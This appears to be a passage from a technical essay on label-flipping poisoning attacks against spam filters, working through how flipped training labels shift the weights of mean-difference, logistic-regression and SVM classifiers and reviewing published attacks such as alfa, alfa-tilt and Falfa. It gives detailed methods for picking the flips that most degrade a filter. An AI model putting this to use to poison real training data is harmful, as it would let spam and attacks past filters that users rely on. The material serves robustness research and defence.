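| 12 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 81 | 75 | 32 |

Overlap reduces the number of flips needed, since flipping the label of a shared email lowers both weights by 0.02. With 12 shared emails, it takes 13 flips to bring both weights to zero or below, compared with 17 for five shared emails and 22 for none.

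But needing fewer flips to lower the weights doesn't always lead to more errors. With no overlap, all ten flips fall on A and leave B untouched. B keeps the boundary high enough that A's weight of 0.05 no longer carries an email over it, so all 30 spam emails with A reach the inbox. With five shared emails, the two weights fall more evenly, and it takes more flips to change any prediction. With 12 shared emails, the classifier breaks down at 13 flips, when both weights are negative and the bias has turned positive, so the 43 legitimate emails with neither word go to the spam folder.

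Recomputing the scores after every flip makes the attack less effective in the example with no overlap. The attacker switches to B after four flips, once A's weight has fallen to 0.17, and alternates from there. After 13 flips the weights are 0.09 and 0.08, and the filter still classifies 93 emails correctly, because both weights have shrunk by similar amounts and the boundary has moved very little. Without recomputing, the attacker does more damage by continuing to flip emails with A after A has stopped being the most important word.

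These examples are small and have abrupt thresholds, and a filter with thousands of words would change more gradually. But they suggest that the attacker should consider which flips work well in combination. One attack by Xiao and colleagues groups labels whose flips have correlated effects on the error, and shared words are one simple source of such correlation.

### Is a high weight a good target?

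The formula n|w_j|/2 is awkward for weight-ranked flipping, because it means that the most important features are also the most expensive to cancel. Here are the three words from the 1,000-message training set, with a rare fourth word added:

| Word | Weight | Messages containing it | Flips to bring the weight to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | +0.190 | 210 | 95 |
| meeting | −0.150 | 180 | 75 |
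| today | +0.005 | 195 | 2.5 |
| jackpot | +0.020 | 20 | 10 |

Cancelling the weight of "today" takes few flips but achieves little, since the filter barely uses the word. However, the attacker can push the weight below zero. Fifty flips of spam containing "today" would take its weight to −0.095 and create a strong false signal in almost a fifth of all mail. The same 50 flips aimed at "prize" would leave its weight at +0.090, which still correctly indicates spam. Since each flip moves either weight by 0.002, a common word with little weight may be a better target than the word with the highest weight.

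An experiment on spam filtering gives similar evidence. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that the filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter was marking too much legitimate mail as spam. The experiment changed the messages rather than the labels, so it didn't measure a flipping attack, but relabelling legitimate mail that contains common words as spam would push the weights in the same direction.

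Rare words raise the opposite problem in logistic regression. With penalty λ‖w‖², the weight of a word found in c_j messages cannot exceed c_j/(2λ), but when the penalty is weak, this limit is high enough for a word in a handful of messages to get a very large weight. Cancelling that weight would affect only those few messages and others like them. The mean-difference rule avoids this problem because it limits the weight to c_j/n, so rare words never rank high. For logistic regression, multiplying each weight by the word's standard deviation, as in the second step of the method, partly corrects the ranking. A word in 1% of messages has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and a word in 30% has one of about 0.46, so the rare word needs a weight more than four times as large to rank equally.

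Small groups can still be worth attacking if the budget is large enough to change the label of the whole group. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (2021) describes an attack that summarises the training set as labelled clusters, then uses its budget on clusters whose labels it can change, which tend to be the small ones. Changing a cluster's label takes flips on roughly half of its examples but makes the summary model wrong about all of them, which would explain why the attack can raise training error by up to twice its budget. In the paper's experiments, the attack produced significantly higher test error than other label-flipping attacks on several kinds of model. However, the clusters are groups of similar examples, so by this logic a rare word is a good target only if the messages containing it also resemble each other in other ways.

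Correlated features make individual weights hard to interpret. If "prize" and "winner" always occur together, a penalty on squared weights splits the weight equally between them, because two weights of 0.4 have a smaller sum of squares (0.32) than one weight of 0.8 (0.64). Either word may then rank too low to be included in T, even though the pair is the strongest signal in the data. Ranking by the full margin avoids this mistake because it adds the two contributions.

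Two words can also signal the same thing in different messages. If half the prize scams say "prize" and the other half say "winner", flips aimed at "prize" leave the weight on "winner" intact, and the filter still catches half the scams. A larger T covers both words but divides the budget between them.

### Has anyone tested it?

*Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2017) examines a targeted attack on an SVM and proposes a new metric for detecting such attacks while they are happening. Wang and Chaudhuri, who call it the closest work to their own, describe the attack as poisoning a stream so that the final classifier gets one pre-specified input wrong. Neither their description nor the paper's abstract, which refers to manipulating training data in general, mentions ranking features by weight.

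A ranking attack is also harder on a stream of messages than on a stored dataset. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, class earlier work on SVMs and data streams as heuristic and "clairvoyant", meaning that the attacker acts step by step but already knows all the future data. Without that knowledge, an attacker cannot rank all the examples and pick the highest. They would have to decide on each message as it arrived, perhaps by flipping the label of any message whose score exceeded a cutoff.

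A message's effect can also depend on when it arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri studied linear classifiers that update their weights after each example, usually in smaller and smaller steps, and found that classifiers whose steps shrink quickly are more vulnerable. Two messages with identical words can therefore have quite different effects at different times, and a score based only on words doesn't account for this. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks change only the features and keep the labels fixed. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) covers label flips against a logistic regression that learns from a stream of handwritten digits, but the attacker changes labels to steer the model towards a chosen target.

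Other attacks rank training examples by their estimated effect. The greedy method in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) retrains a linear classifier to find the single flip that most increases validation error, keeps that flip and repeats. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attacks individual predictions by ordering training labels by their distance from the test point, or by influence, an estimate of how much a flip would change the loss at that point. For logistic regression, flipping example i lowers the test point's score by an estimated y_i x_i·(H⁻¹x), where x is the test point and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. Replacing H⁻¹x with w gives the full weight-based score. Influence and weight ranking both project the training examples onto a direction, but only influence accounts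 for how the other weights readjust after retraining.

The attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) comes closer to choosing examples by their features. The attacker picks a subpopulation with a filter, draws examples that pass it and adds them to the training set with the wrong label, aiming to damage predictions for that group while leaving others alone. An attack on spam containing "prize" concentrates its effects similarly, but the subpopulation attack adds new examples instead of relabelling existing ones, and it doesn't require the shared features to have large weights.

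*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) compares two attacks that plant a backdoor in an image classifier, so that it misclassifies images carrying a hidden pattern. One attack is optimised, and the other is a simpler baseline that selects images by an inner product, the same operation as the weight-based score. The two attacks selected different images and differed greatly in strength, which is a reason to doubt that a single inner product can find the best labels to flip. However, this evidence comes from deep networks and attacks with a different goal.

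In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) examine how the structure of the features affects poisoning across six learning algorithms and four security datasets. But they flip between 5% and 25% of labels at random, so their results cannot show whether targeting important features would do more harm.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the closest published match to the scoring rule. Their attacker scores each example by Δ·x_i, where Δ is the direction in which correct labels would move the weights at that training step, and then chooses labels that oppose Δ. When all the weights are zero, logistic regression gives every example a probability of 0.5, and Δ is exactly half the mean-difference weight vector. The first round of flips is therefore the one that weight ranking would choose with every feature in T. Later,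 Δ depends on how far the model's predictions still are from the correct labels, so the two rankings can differ.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that their greedy choice is optimal at each step, in that it opposes Δ as strongly as possible, which is again a stand-in for raising the error. In the text they recommend choosing the scores of greatest magnitude, but their pseudocode takes the smallest scores, which would use up the negative ones first and flip labels mostly in one direction. The text's version fits the objective better, provided the attacker skips examples whose labels already suit the attack.

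None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking features by weight. A direct test would compare flipping spam that contains a high-weight word with flipping the same number of spam messages that contain an equally common word of lower weight, or that are chosen by the full margin. The first comparison would show whether weight matters when frequency is held fixed, and the second would show whether selecting by a few features works better than ranking by the margin.

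## How a support vector machine responds to concentrated flips

When an SVM retrains on flipped labels, the correctly labeled emails can offset some of the flipped ones by taking larger multipliers. Weights learned from clean data don't show how much of this resistance the training set has or which emails provide it.

### What changes for the flipped email

Because C caps every multiplier, one email can add or subtract at most C·x from the weights, however badly the SVM misclassifies it. If the boundary has not yet moved, a flip turns an email's margin from m into −m. With y as the original label, this has the following effect on the email's own term in the weights:

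| Margin before the flip | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Change in the email's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (reserve point) | 0 | C | −C·y·x |
| Between −1 and 1 (error vector) | C | C | −2C·y·x |
| Below −1 (error vector) | C | 0 | −C·y·x |

Flipping an error vector near the boundary changes its term by twice as much as flipping a reserve point. But a confidently classified email usually has more of the features the SVM relies on, so its term pulls harder against the current weights. Ignoring the bias, an email with margin m pulls with strength 2C·m if it is a correctly classified error vector and C·m if it is a reserve point. The pull is C at a margin of 0.5 and 3C at a margin of 3. Any email with a margin above 2 therefore pulls harder than every error vector.

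Xiao and colleagues also favour flipping reserve points, in an attack designed to tilt the boundary as far as possible. They reason that a flipped reserve point is likely to become a support vector, which draws the boundary towards it. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) notes that attacks on features mainly threaten points near the boundary, whereas flipped labels can affect distant points as well.

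### The correct labels push back

A small example shows how the other emails respond. Suppose a filter has one numerical feature. Ten legitimate emails have the value −1, ten spam emails have the value 1 and five more spam emails have the value 7. With C = 1 the SVM learns w = 1 and b = 0, so the five emails at 7 are reserve points with a margin of 7. The attacker flips them one at a time:

| Emails flipped at 7 | Total multiplier of the ten spam emails at 1 | Weight | Position of the boundary |
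|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.25 | 3 |

The first two flips don't move the boundary. Each one requires another 4 units of multiplier from the ten spam emails at 1, and their total stays below the cap of 10. The third flip would require a total of 12.5 units, which exceeds the cap, so the boundary jumps to 3 and all ten of these emails go to the inbox.

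The cap on influence therefore limits the correct labels as well as the flipped ones. Raising C does not help the filter in this example because it raises both limits together. Flipping spam at 1 would have the same effect on the ten emails but take five flips, so the distant emails are better targets.

### One word, with an SVM

In the earlier set of 100 emails, word A occurs in 30 spam emails and 5 legitimate ones. Of the other 65 emails, 20 are spam and 45 are legitimate. An SVM with only a weight w for word A and a bias b gives the score u = w + b to emails that contain A and the score b to the rest.

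Suppose P of the emails with A carry spam labels and N carry legitimate ones. For u between −1 and 1, their total hinge loss is

P(1 − u) + N(1 + u) = P + N − (P − N)u.

If P is larger than N, the loss falls as u rises to 1. Above 1, the spam emails have zero loss and the loss from the legitimate ones keeps rising, so the minimum is at u = 1. If N is larger, the minimum is at u = −1. The size of the majority doesn't affect where the minimum is, as long as C is large enough for the loss to outweigh the penalty on w. For emails without A, the legitimate labels are in the majority, so b = −1. The clean SVM therefore has w = 2 and classifies 75 emails correctly.

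At C = 10, flipping the labels of twelve spam emails containing A leaves 18 emails with A labelled as spam and 17 as legitimate. Lowering u slightly from 1 would reduce the penalty by 2 per unit of u but increase the loss by C(P − N) = 10 per unit, so the weight stays at 2. The thirteenth flip puts legitimate labels in the majority, so the best value of u becomes −1 and the weight falls to 0. The classifier then sends every email to the inbox, which is right for only 50 of them.

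| Labels flipped | Weight of A, mean-difference rule | Weight of A, SVM with C = 10 | Emails correct, C = 10 | Weight of A, SVM with C = 0.1 | Emails correct, C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 75 | 2 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 2 | 75 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 75 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 2 | 75 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 13 | −0.01 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The multipliers show how close the SVM is to failing, but the weight does not. After 12 flips, the multipliers of the 17 emails with A that carry legitimate labels are all at the cap and total 170. To keep the weight at 2, the multipliers of the 18 remaining spam emails must total 172 out of a possible 180. The next flip raises the required total to 182 and lowers the maximum to 170.

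Under the mean-difference rule, the weight falls steadily, so someone who retrained the filter regularly could see the attack in progress. With the SVM at C = 10, they would see no change in the weight until the filter failed. At C = 0.1, the weight falls gradually because the penalty now matters, but the filter also fails sooner. An email with A scores w − 1, which becomes negative after eight flips.

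Once the SVM fails, it still classifies all 50 legitimate emails correctly. After 13 flips, the mean-difference rule with its bias halfway between the class averages gets 25 right.

### Why the best next flip can be hard to see

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, argue that choosing flips greedily from the current classifier alone is ineffective, because any single flip may change the classifier and make the attacker's ranking of flips outdated. They conclude that an attacker essentially has to compare combinations of flips and anticipate how each would change the SVM.

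For the one-word SVM at C = 10, the effect of label flips can depend heavily on which ones are combined. Thirteen flips of spam with A reduce accuracy to 50%. Flipping twelve spam emails with A and twelve legitimate emails without it, 24 labels in all, would have no effect, because each group would keep its original majority by one email. Testing each flip by retraining would not help an attacker much. None of the first twelve flips changes the weight or the error, so an attacker who looked only one flip ahead would have no reason to prefer any of them.

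Weight-ranked flipping succeeds in this example because it keeps targeting the same emails even before the flips show any effect. Ranking by confidence does worse because all 75 correctly classified emails have a margin of exactly 1, so the ranking does not separate spam with A from legitimate email without A. An attacker who picks among them at random needs more than 20 flips on average to reverse either majority. Restricting the ranking to one word concentrates the flips where they can add up, an advantage that the mean-difference analysis does not show.

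Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give a good reason to doubt that a single ranking produces the best possible attack, but "ineffective" is too strong. In their own experiments with a linear SVM, flipping the labels of the points furthest from the original boundary did about as well as their optimised attack on several datasets. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that a fixed ranking can raise the error too far. With a nonlinear SVM, the furthest-first flips sometimes pushed the error above 50%, where a user could get useful predictions by reversing the classifier's output. They attribute this to the ranking, which is based only on the current classifier and doesn't account for how the flips will change it.

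### Redundant words hide which emails matter

If several words signal spam, a large weight may depend on only a few of the emails that contain the word. Take a new set of 100 emails, again with 50 spam, and an SVM with C = 10 that sees only "prize" and "winner":

| Words in the email | Spam | Legitimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Only "prize" | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Only "winner" | 10 | 2 | 1 |
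| Neither | 10 | 46 | −1 |

The words "prize" and "winner" each have a weight of 2, the bias is −1, and the SVM classifies 86 emails correctly. The 20 emails with both words are reserve points, so they contribute nothing to either weight. The weight of "prize" depends on the emails that contain "prize" without "winner".

If the attacker flips five of the ten spam emails with only "prize", the emails with only that word have seven legitimate labels and five spam labels, and the weight of "prize" falls from 2 to 0. Under the mean-difference rule, bringing the weight to zero would have taken 14 flips, since "prize" occurs in 30 spam emails and only two legitimate ones.

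If the attacker instead flips five of the emails with both words, the SVM doesn't change. These emails have the highest margins in the training set, so a ranking by confidence would choose them first. To lower their scores, the SVM would have to mislabel emails with only one of the words, and it takes more than seven flips to make that worthwhile. Ranking by the weight of "prize" alone isn't much better, since all 30 spam emails containing the word get the same score and only ten of them are useful targets.

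Even the successful attack does limited damage. "Winner" keeps its weight of 2, so the filter still catches all the spam that contains both words. The number of correct classifications falls only from 86 to 78, although the attack removes one of the two most important weights.

Flipping confident emails was the better attack in the earlier example with emails at 7, but it is not in this one. There, a flipped email at 7 conflicts with the ten spam emails at 1 because all of them depend on the same weight, and its large feature value gives it four times their leverage. Here, an email with both "prize" and "winner" has only a little more leverage than an email with one of the words. Margins therefore help to rank the targets, but measuring the effect of the flips still requires retraining the SVM.

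### With a small C, flips stop interacting

A sufficiently small C removes these interactions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that, in an SVM without a bias term, every multiplier equals C for every possible labelling of the training set if

C · max_i Σ_j |x_i·x_j| ≤ 1.

The proof takes one step. In the dual problem, raising α_i changes the quantity being minimised at the rate

Σ_j α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j) − 1.

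No multiplier exceeds C, so the sum is at most C Σ_j |x_i·x_j|, which is at most 1 under the condition. Raising a multiplier therefore never worsens the dual objective, and all of the multipliers end up at C. Flipping labels changes only the signs of the terms, and the bound uses their absolute values, so the argument holds after any number of flips.

This condition is easier to meet than van Rooyen and colleagues' condition, C ≤ 1/(nR²), because two messages usually share far fewer words than the longest message contains. With 1,000 messages of 100 different words each, and ten words in common between a typical pair, C can be about 0.0001, ten times their limit. Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that a strong enough penalty leads to the mean-difference direction for any twice-differentiable convex loss, including the logistic loss.

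With every multiplier at C, the score of a test email x_t is a plain sum:

f(x_t) = C Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_t).

Suppose the filter classifies this email as spam. Let a_i = y_i (x_i·x_t) be the contribution of training email i, and let S be the total. Flipping the labels in a set F changes the total to S − 2 Σ_{i in F} a_i, so the prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. The attacker's optimal strategy is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first, since no other set of the same size has a larger sum. Mohgaonkar and colleagues build certificates of robustness on this result.

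For word-presence features, a training email's contribution is the number of words it shares with the test email, with a minus sign if the training email is legitimate. In the earlier two-word example, word A occurs in 25 more spam emails than legitimate ones and word B in 18 more, so a test email with both words has S = 25 + 18 = 43. If 12 spam emails contain both words, each contributes 2, and flipping its label lowers S by 4, so 11 flips are enough to make S negative. If the test email contains only A, S is 25 and each flip lowers it by 2, so the attacker needs 13 flips.

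The best flips against one email may not work against another. After the 11 flips above, the emails with A still have 19 spam labels and 16 legitimate ones, so the filter still classifies a message that contains only A as spam. The theorem gives the best attack on a chosen email, not the best way to raise the overall error rate. Ranking by every weight uses the same sum with w in place of x_t, so it is the optimal attack on an imaginary email whose features are proportional to the weights. Real emails may look different.

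The missing bias term matters too. An SVM with an ordinary bias must satisfy Σ α_i y_i = 0, so all its multipliers can equal C only if the two labelled classes are the same size. One-sided flips make the class sizes unequal. In the one-word example with C = 0.01, the clean SVM has a weight of 0.25, the same as under the mean-difference rule, and any bias between −1 and 0.75 fits the labels equally well. After a single flip of spam with A, the weight is still 0.23, but the bias becomes −1 and every email goes to the inbox. Treating the bias as the weight of a constant feature prevents this because the penalty then applies to the bias as well. One flip would lower it only to −0.02.

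Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe a small C as more robust to corrupted labels because it limits the influence of individual points. That is reasonable for their SVM, but the one-word example suggests that a small C can be dangerous when the bias is unpenalised. They also acknowledge that it may not give the best accuracy on clean data. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy was constant for values of C below the threshold and competitive with the accuracy at larger values. Those tests used features from a network already trained to represent images, so a filter working on raw word counts may lose more accuracy.

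How small C must be depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature value quadruples the products x_i·x_j and cuts the permitted C to a quarter. For the handwritten-digit features that Mohgaonkar and colleagues used, the threshold was in the hundreds.

### Nonlinear kernels have no weights to rank

An SVM can learn a curved boundary by replacing the product x_i·x with a kernel k(x_i, x), a function that measures how similar two examples are. Its score is

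f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b.

A common choice is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel, exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²), which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. An RBF SVM has no single weight for each feature. The rate at which its score changes with feature j is

2γ Σ_i α_i y_i (x_ij − x_j) k(x_i, x),

which depends on the email x itself. The same word can raise the score of one email and lower the score of another, so step 1 of weight-ranked flipping has no weights to read.

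An attacker can still rank training examples by their margin, y_i f(x_i), whatever the kernel. If C is small enough, the optimality result also holds with k(x_i, x_t) in place of x_i·x_t. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the SVM then behaves like a weighted nearest-neighbour model, in which training examples vote on each prediction and the most similar ones count most. The attacker flips the labels of the examples that most strongly support the prediction.

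The values of an RBF kernel never exceed 1, and some earlier work recommended such bounded kernels to limit the effect of altered training data. Xiao and colleagues found that bounded kernels don't help against label flips. These kernels protect against extreme feature values, but a label flipper doesn't change the features. An RBF kernel may even make the SVM more vulnerable, because a few well-placed flips can bend a curved boundary more easily than they can turn a flat one.

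Another explanation for the same weakness, from Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, is that examples are more thinly spread in the space defined by an RBF kernel, so each label controls more of the boundary. With 200 training examples from the gisette dataset, their optimised attack had to flip about 38% of the labels to bring a linear SVM to 50% error, but only 18% for an RBF SVM. Some of the other differences between the two kernels are less convincing. On covtype with 100 training examples, flipping 2.5% of the labels at random brought the RBF SVM to 50% error, so that classifier was probably close to guessing before the attack.

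### Some datasets are hard to poison

The data can also protect a linear classifier. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, compared several leading attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression. These attacks add new examples with chosen features and labels instead of flipping existing labels. On any one dataset, the attacks usually performed about equally well, but their effects varied greatly between datasets.

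Suya and colleagues explain this using three quantities, all measured on the scale of the classifier's scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores that a permitted example could have. Classes with high separation and low spread should be hard to poison, especially if the range is small. For a linear SVM and an attacker who adds examples equal to 3% of the training set, they found:

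| Dataset | Error before the attack | Increase in error, percentage points | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

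Low error on clean data does not guarantee robustness. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary, the error before the attack fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33 percentage points. The Adult classifier makes many mistakes before the attack and barely gets worse. However, the Adult figures for separation and spread leave out the test examples that the clean classifier already gets wrong, and including them weakens the match with the increase in error. The real-data results are correlations, but Suya and colleagues also found that changing one factor at a time on handwritten 1s and 7s changed the vulnerability gradually, which supports a causal explanation.

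Their theory also helps explain why confident examples can be good targets for flipping. They use a simplified model with one feature, two equally spread bell-shaped classes and a weight of either 1 or −1, and prove that the best examples to add lie at the extreme ends of the permitted range and carry the wrong labels. Flipping the most confident training examples produces similar points, although the attacker can only use existing examples.

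The optimal attack in this model either shifts the boundary or reverses the sign of the weight. Greater separation between the classes makes a reversal harder but more damaging if it happens, because a classifier that was nearly always right becomes nearly always wrong.

For more general data, Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error after poisoning. For the hinge loss it is the average loss of the clean classifier plus ε(1 + range), where ε is the number of added examples as a share of the clean training set. Similar reasoning gives a limit for flips. The retrained SVM minimises its loss on the flipped labels, so that loss cannot exceed what the old weights would incur. Flipping an example with margin m adds at most 1 + m to the old weights' loss. If the attacker flips a share ε of the labels and no flipped example has a margin above M, the error on the training examples, judged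 by their true labels, is at most

L + ε(2 + M),

where L is the average clean loss including the penalty on the weights. With L = 0.02 and a flip budget of 3%, the limit is 14% if M is 2 and 29% if M is 7. The limit is often loose, but it shows why a tight cluster of examples with margins just above 1 gives a label flipper little to work with.

Label flips may do less damage on Enron than injected emails, since an attacker who writes new emails can fill them with far more high-weight words than any real message contains. A test by Suya and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this freedom matters. They filtered out extreme examples, which raised the ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter. Most of the damage therefore did not depend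 on extreme emails, which suggests that a dataset whose classes overlap this much would also be vulnerable to well-chosen flips.

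## Attacks that search for the worst combination of flips

Weight-ranked flipping scores every example once, using a classifier trained on correct labels. But the victim retrains on the altered labels, and, as in the SVM examples, the effect of a flip can depend on which other labels the attacker changes. Several published attacks try to account for this.

### The attacker's full problem

Let y stand for the correct labels, z for the labels after the attack and f_z for the classifier that the victim learns from z. Xiao and colleagues set out the attacker's problem as

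maximise over z: the error of f_z on clean data,

subject to: f_z is the result of training on the pairs (x_i, z_i), and z differs from y in at most L places.

Finding the worst combination of flips is a bilevel problem, because the victim's training problem is nested inside the attacker's. To measure how much harm a set of flips does, the attacker has to train a classifier on the data with those labels flipped.

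The attacker also needs a substitute for future mail. Xiao and colleagues use the training examples with their correct labels. They maximise the hinge loss plus the SVM's penalty on the weights, rather than the number of errors, so large weights raise the attacker's score even though they do no harm by themselves. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* assumes the attacker has a separate validation set from the same source as the victim's data, and calls this assumption unrealistic but useful for studying the worst case.

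Checking every combination of flips is impractical for all but tiny datasets. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Ranking flips by the harm each does alone does not reliably find the worst set, because the classifier is retrained on all of them together and the effect of one flip depends on the others. Xiao and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so practical attacks solve easier versions of it.

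### Retraining for every trial flip

The greedy attack in *Label Sanitization* trains one classifier for each label it might flip, keeps the flip that raises the validation loss most, and repeats. It takes 1,810 training runs to choose 20 flips among 100 examples and would take about 4.9 million to choose 500 among 10,000 messages, while weight ranking needs one training run.

In return, the attacker sees how the other weights readjust after each flip. Measuring the loss instead of the number of errors also helps, since the loss can rise before any prediction changes. But the attack never undoes a flip, and because it evaluates only one flip at a time, it would miss the 13-flip attack on the one-word SVM.

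The correlated-clusters attack, also by Xiao and colleagues, develops several sets of flips at once. It begins with random single flips and treats each as a cluster. For every cluster, it tries a random selection of further changes, retrains after each one and counts the errors on the correctly labelled training data. The change that causes the most errors creates a new cluster, and the attack discards the existing cluster that causes the fewest. If a cluster exceeds the flip budget, the attack reverses the flip whose removal leaves the most errors.

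This lets a flip that looks mediocre at first succeed later in combination with others. The search takes a lot of computation, because each new cluster requires about L more training runs, where L is the flip budget. It also has nothing to guide it while every trial change leaves the error the same, although its random choices may eventually get it past such a plateau.

### Turning the boundary

The 2011 attack by Biggio and colleagues needs far fewer training runs. It generates many candidate sets of flips using a cheap rule and keeps the set that causes the highest test error. Xiao and colleagues use the same kind of rule in their own version, alfa-tilt, where each example gets the score

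v_i = α_i/C − β₁s_i − β₂q_i.

Here α_i is the example's multiplier in the clean SVM, s_i is its margin and q_i is its margin under a randomly drawn hyperplane. The attack divides each set of margins by its largest value and flips the L labels with the lowest scores. It then draws another hyperplane and repeats. Xiao and colleagues suggest setting β₁ and β₂ to 0.1.

The first two terms favour confidently classified examples. The random hyperplane coordinates flips between the two classes. If it puts a spam message on its positive side or a legitimate message on its negative side, q_i is positive and the message is more likely to be flipped. Under the mean-difference rule, flipping any such message pushes w away from the hyperplane's weights (ignoring the bias), so flips in both classes push w in a common direction.

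A sideways push matters because shrinking the weights may not change any predictions. The two-class model from the discussion of random flips gives an idea of the size of the effect. With ‖μ‖ = 1.5, far more examples than features and a flip budget of 20%, the mean-difference rule behaves as follows:

| Labels flipped | Rotation of the boundary | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 0° | 93% |
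| Most confident 20% | 0° | 93% |
| Top 20% along a direction at right angles to w | 32° | 90% |
| Top 20% along a direction 52° from w | 38° | 88% |

A random hyperplane in hundreds of dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to w, so it supplies the sideways part. The best direction in this model combines that part with confidence, as the attack's formula does. These calculations are for an idealised dataset, and the ranking of the attacks changes with a larger budget. With a 30% budget, flipping the most confident examples reverses the weights and cuts accuracy to 7%, while flips perpendicular to w leave it at 84%.

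Alfa-tilt differs from the 2011 attack in how it compares the candidate sets. Instead of the test error, it uses the angle between the clean weights w and the retrained weights w′, which it calculates from

cos θ = (w′·w) / (‖w′‖‖w‖).

The paper has the attacker maximise this cosine, which would select the candidate that turns the boundary least. The surrounding text makes clear that the attacker wants a large angle, so the attacker should minimise the cosine.

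Xiao and colleagues justify the angle as a measure of harm by assuming that the data are spread uniformly through feature space, which is unlikely for email. The angle also doesn't depend on the classifier's bias term. If one-sided flips shift the boundary without turning it, many more messages may be misclassified even though the angle stays at zero.

With β₁ and β₂ at 0.1, the multiplier usually dominates the score because α_i/C ranges from 0 to 1, so the attack tends to flip reserve points before error vectors. Some reserve points are useless as targets, such as the emails that contained both "prize" and "winner". However, alfa-tilt retrains the SVM on every candidate set, so it rejects a useless set if another set turns the boundary.

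### Finding labels that fit a different classifier

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert designed the original alfa, short for adversarial label flip attack, around a different idea. The attacker looks for labels that the clean classifier fits badly but that some other classifier fits well. Since the victim minimises the loss on whatever labels it receives, it should then learn the other classifier. For an SVM, the attacker solves

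minimise over z and f: ½ w·w + C Σ [loss of f on (x_i, z_i) − loss of the clean classifier on (x_i, z_i)].

The attack alternates between two steps. One step fixes the labels and finds the best f by ordinary SVM training, which is a quadratic program. The other fixes f and chooses the labels, which is a linear program if labels can be partly flipped. Neither step raises the objective, and the process usually settles within five to ten rounds. The attacker then fully flips the labels with the largest flipped fractions. With 300 training examples, the calculation took about three seconds.

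When every flip costs the same, the linear program amounts to a ranking. Let m be an example's margin under the clean classifier and m′ its margin under the new one, both measured with the correct label. The score is

D(m) − D(m′), where D(m) = max(0, 1 + m) − max(0, 1 − m).

D(m) is the extra hinge loss a classifier has on an example if the label flips, and it rises with the margin m. Before the first round, Alfa sets the new classifier's losses to zero, so the score is just D(m). It therefore begins by flipping the most confidently classified examples, much as weight ranking does when it uses every feature. Alfa then retrains the classifier and moves its flips towards the examples whose margins have fallen most.

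This correction can fail if the first flips have no effect. In the one-word example with C = 10, all the correctly classified emails tie in the first round. With a budget of 13, fewer than one in 1,000 random choices would reverse the majority among either the emails with word A or those without it. After any other choice, retraining returns the same SVM and every score is zero, so the attacker learns nothing about which emails to try next. If the attacker instead starts with 13 spam emails containing A, the SVM changes and those emails score 4, the highest score, so the choice is stable. Ranking by the weight of A could supply a starting point that alfa is unlikely to find on its own.

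Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapt alfa to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. Their attack, Falfa, has a simpler score because flipping a label changes this loss by exactly the example's margin. D(m) is just m, and the score is m − m′. For a linear classifier, that equals

y_i (w − w′)·x_i + y_i (b − b′),

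where w′ and b′ come from training on the flips chosen so far. Under the mean-difference rule, w − w′ is the sum of y_i x_i over the flipped examples, multiplied by 2/n. Each round therefore favours examples that resemble those already flipped, which concentrates the attack.

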